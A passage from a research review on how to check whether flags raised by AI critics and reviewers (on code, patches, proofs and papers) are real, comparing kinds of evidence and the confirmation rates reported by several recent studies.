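Some matched flags fail such a check. Mahmud gave two AI judges the reasons behind 1,309 correct rejections of faulty hardware designs, along with the output of the failed simulation. They judged that 94% of the reasons named the real defect. Some of the rest described defects that did not exist. In *Solver to System*, the human expert found false claims about the code in four of ten explanations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, although all ten had correctly called the program invalid. A study can estimate how many of its matched flags are spurious by checking a random sample of them in the same batch as the unmatched ones.

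### Stronger evidence than opinion

Checkers can replace some opinions with evidence that anyone can inspect. Each kind settles a different question:

| Evidence | What it settles | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Failing test or program that triggers the flaw | The code behaves as the flag claims on that input | Whether the behaviour is wrong; flaws of design or readability |
| Counterexample | A general claim is false as stated | Gaps in the proof of a true theorem |
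| Formal proof check | A formal version of the statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal version means what the text means |
| Confirmation by the author or maintainer | Someone who knows the intention accepts the flaw | Flaws that they dispute, ignore or never hear about |
| Agreement between independent experts | The claim survives scrutiny on matters that no test covers | Mistakes that the experts share |

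Running the code is a quick way to expose some spurious flags. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI critics sometimes objected to correct solutions to programming-contest problems after tracing the code by hand and getting a step wrong. Running the code once on the same input would refute such an objection.

However, a failing test does not prove the code is wrong. Shen and colleagues labelled patches using tests from the official fix for each problem, and these could check for details the problem report never mentioned. An AI coder judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 patches labelled wrong. It judged that the report did not require the behaviour for 32 and found 14 unclear. The other three had no failing test.

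The tests also missed real defects. Of the 27 rejections of "correct" patches, the coders judged that 18 described a real defect that the official fix shared. Another five described a real defect outside the scope of the report, and one described a real defect within it. One complaint described a defect that did not occur, and the coders could not verify the other two. Under the strict rule, all 27 would have counted as false alarms. No person checked these judgments, and the coders came from the same model family as the reviewers. The coders also agreed poorly (kappa of 0.20) on whether a complaint went beyond the purpose of the change.

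**Formal proofs.** A proof checker such as Lean can refute a flag by verifying the step that the critic attacked, or confirm it by verifying a counterexample. If nobody manages to formalise the step, the flag remains undecided. Formalising a theorem can also hide its flaw. Some of the *Annals of Mathematics* theorems described earlier omitted a necessary assumption. An expert who added the missing assumption without noticing would formalise a true theorem and reject a correct flag about the printed one.

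**Authors and maintainers.** Son and colleagues accepted an error only if the authors had withdrawn the paper over it or admitted it in reply to a comment on PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published research. Without such an acknowledgement, they left out even errors that seemed evident. A listed error is therefore very likely to be real, but the list includes only errors that authors noticed and were willing to admit. Silence from an author or maintainer is weak evidence that a flag is false, because the bug-finding data suggested that most real bugs in old code may go unfixed for a decade.

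### Confirmation rates in recent studies

The highest confirmation rate comes from a task that is easy to check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) had a language model look for invalid benchmark questions, using each question, its official answer and several sample responses. Human reviewers inspected 100 questions and found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of faulty automatic grading. The model's flags had a precision of 98%. An expert can usually confirm a grading fault by comparing a response with the official answer, which takes far less judgment than assessing a proof.

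| Flags | Confirmed as real | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid benchmark questions (*Fantastic Bugs*) | 98% | Human experts |
| Rejections of "correct" patches (Shen and colleagues) | 24 of 27 (89%) | AI coders |
| Unlisted bugs in old code (Paina and colleagues) | 84% | AI judges asked to demonstrate each bug |
| Mistakes in published AI papers (*To Err Is Human*) | 83% | The researchers who built the checker |
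| Code-review comments (Zhang and colleagues) | 61% | Human experts, after an adjustment by the researchers |
| Unlisted errors in withdrawn papers (Son and colleagues) | One flag | Human experts, who consulted authors when unsure |

Only Son and colleagues asked the people who had produced the work to check the flags, and those people confirmed the fewest. But the flags in that study also came from older models and concerned specialised science, so the table does not show that stricter checkers confirm fewer flags. Researchers could test that by giving the same batch of flags, including some known to be false as controls, to the study team, outside experts and the people who produced the work.
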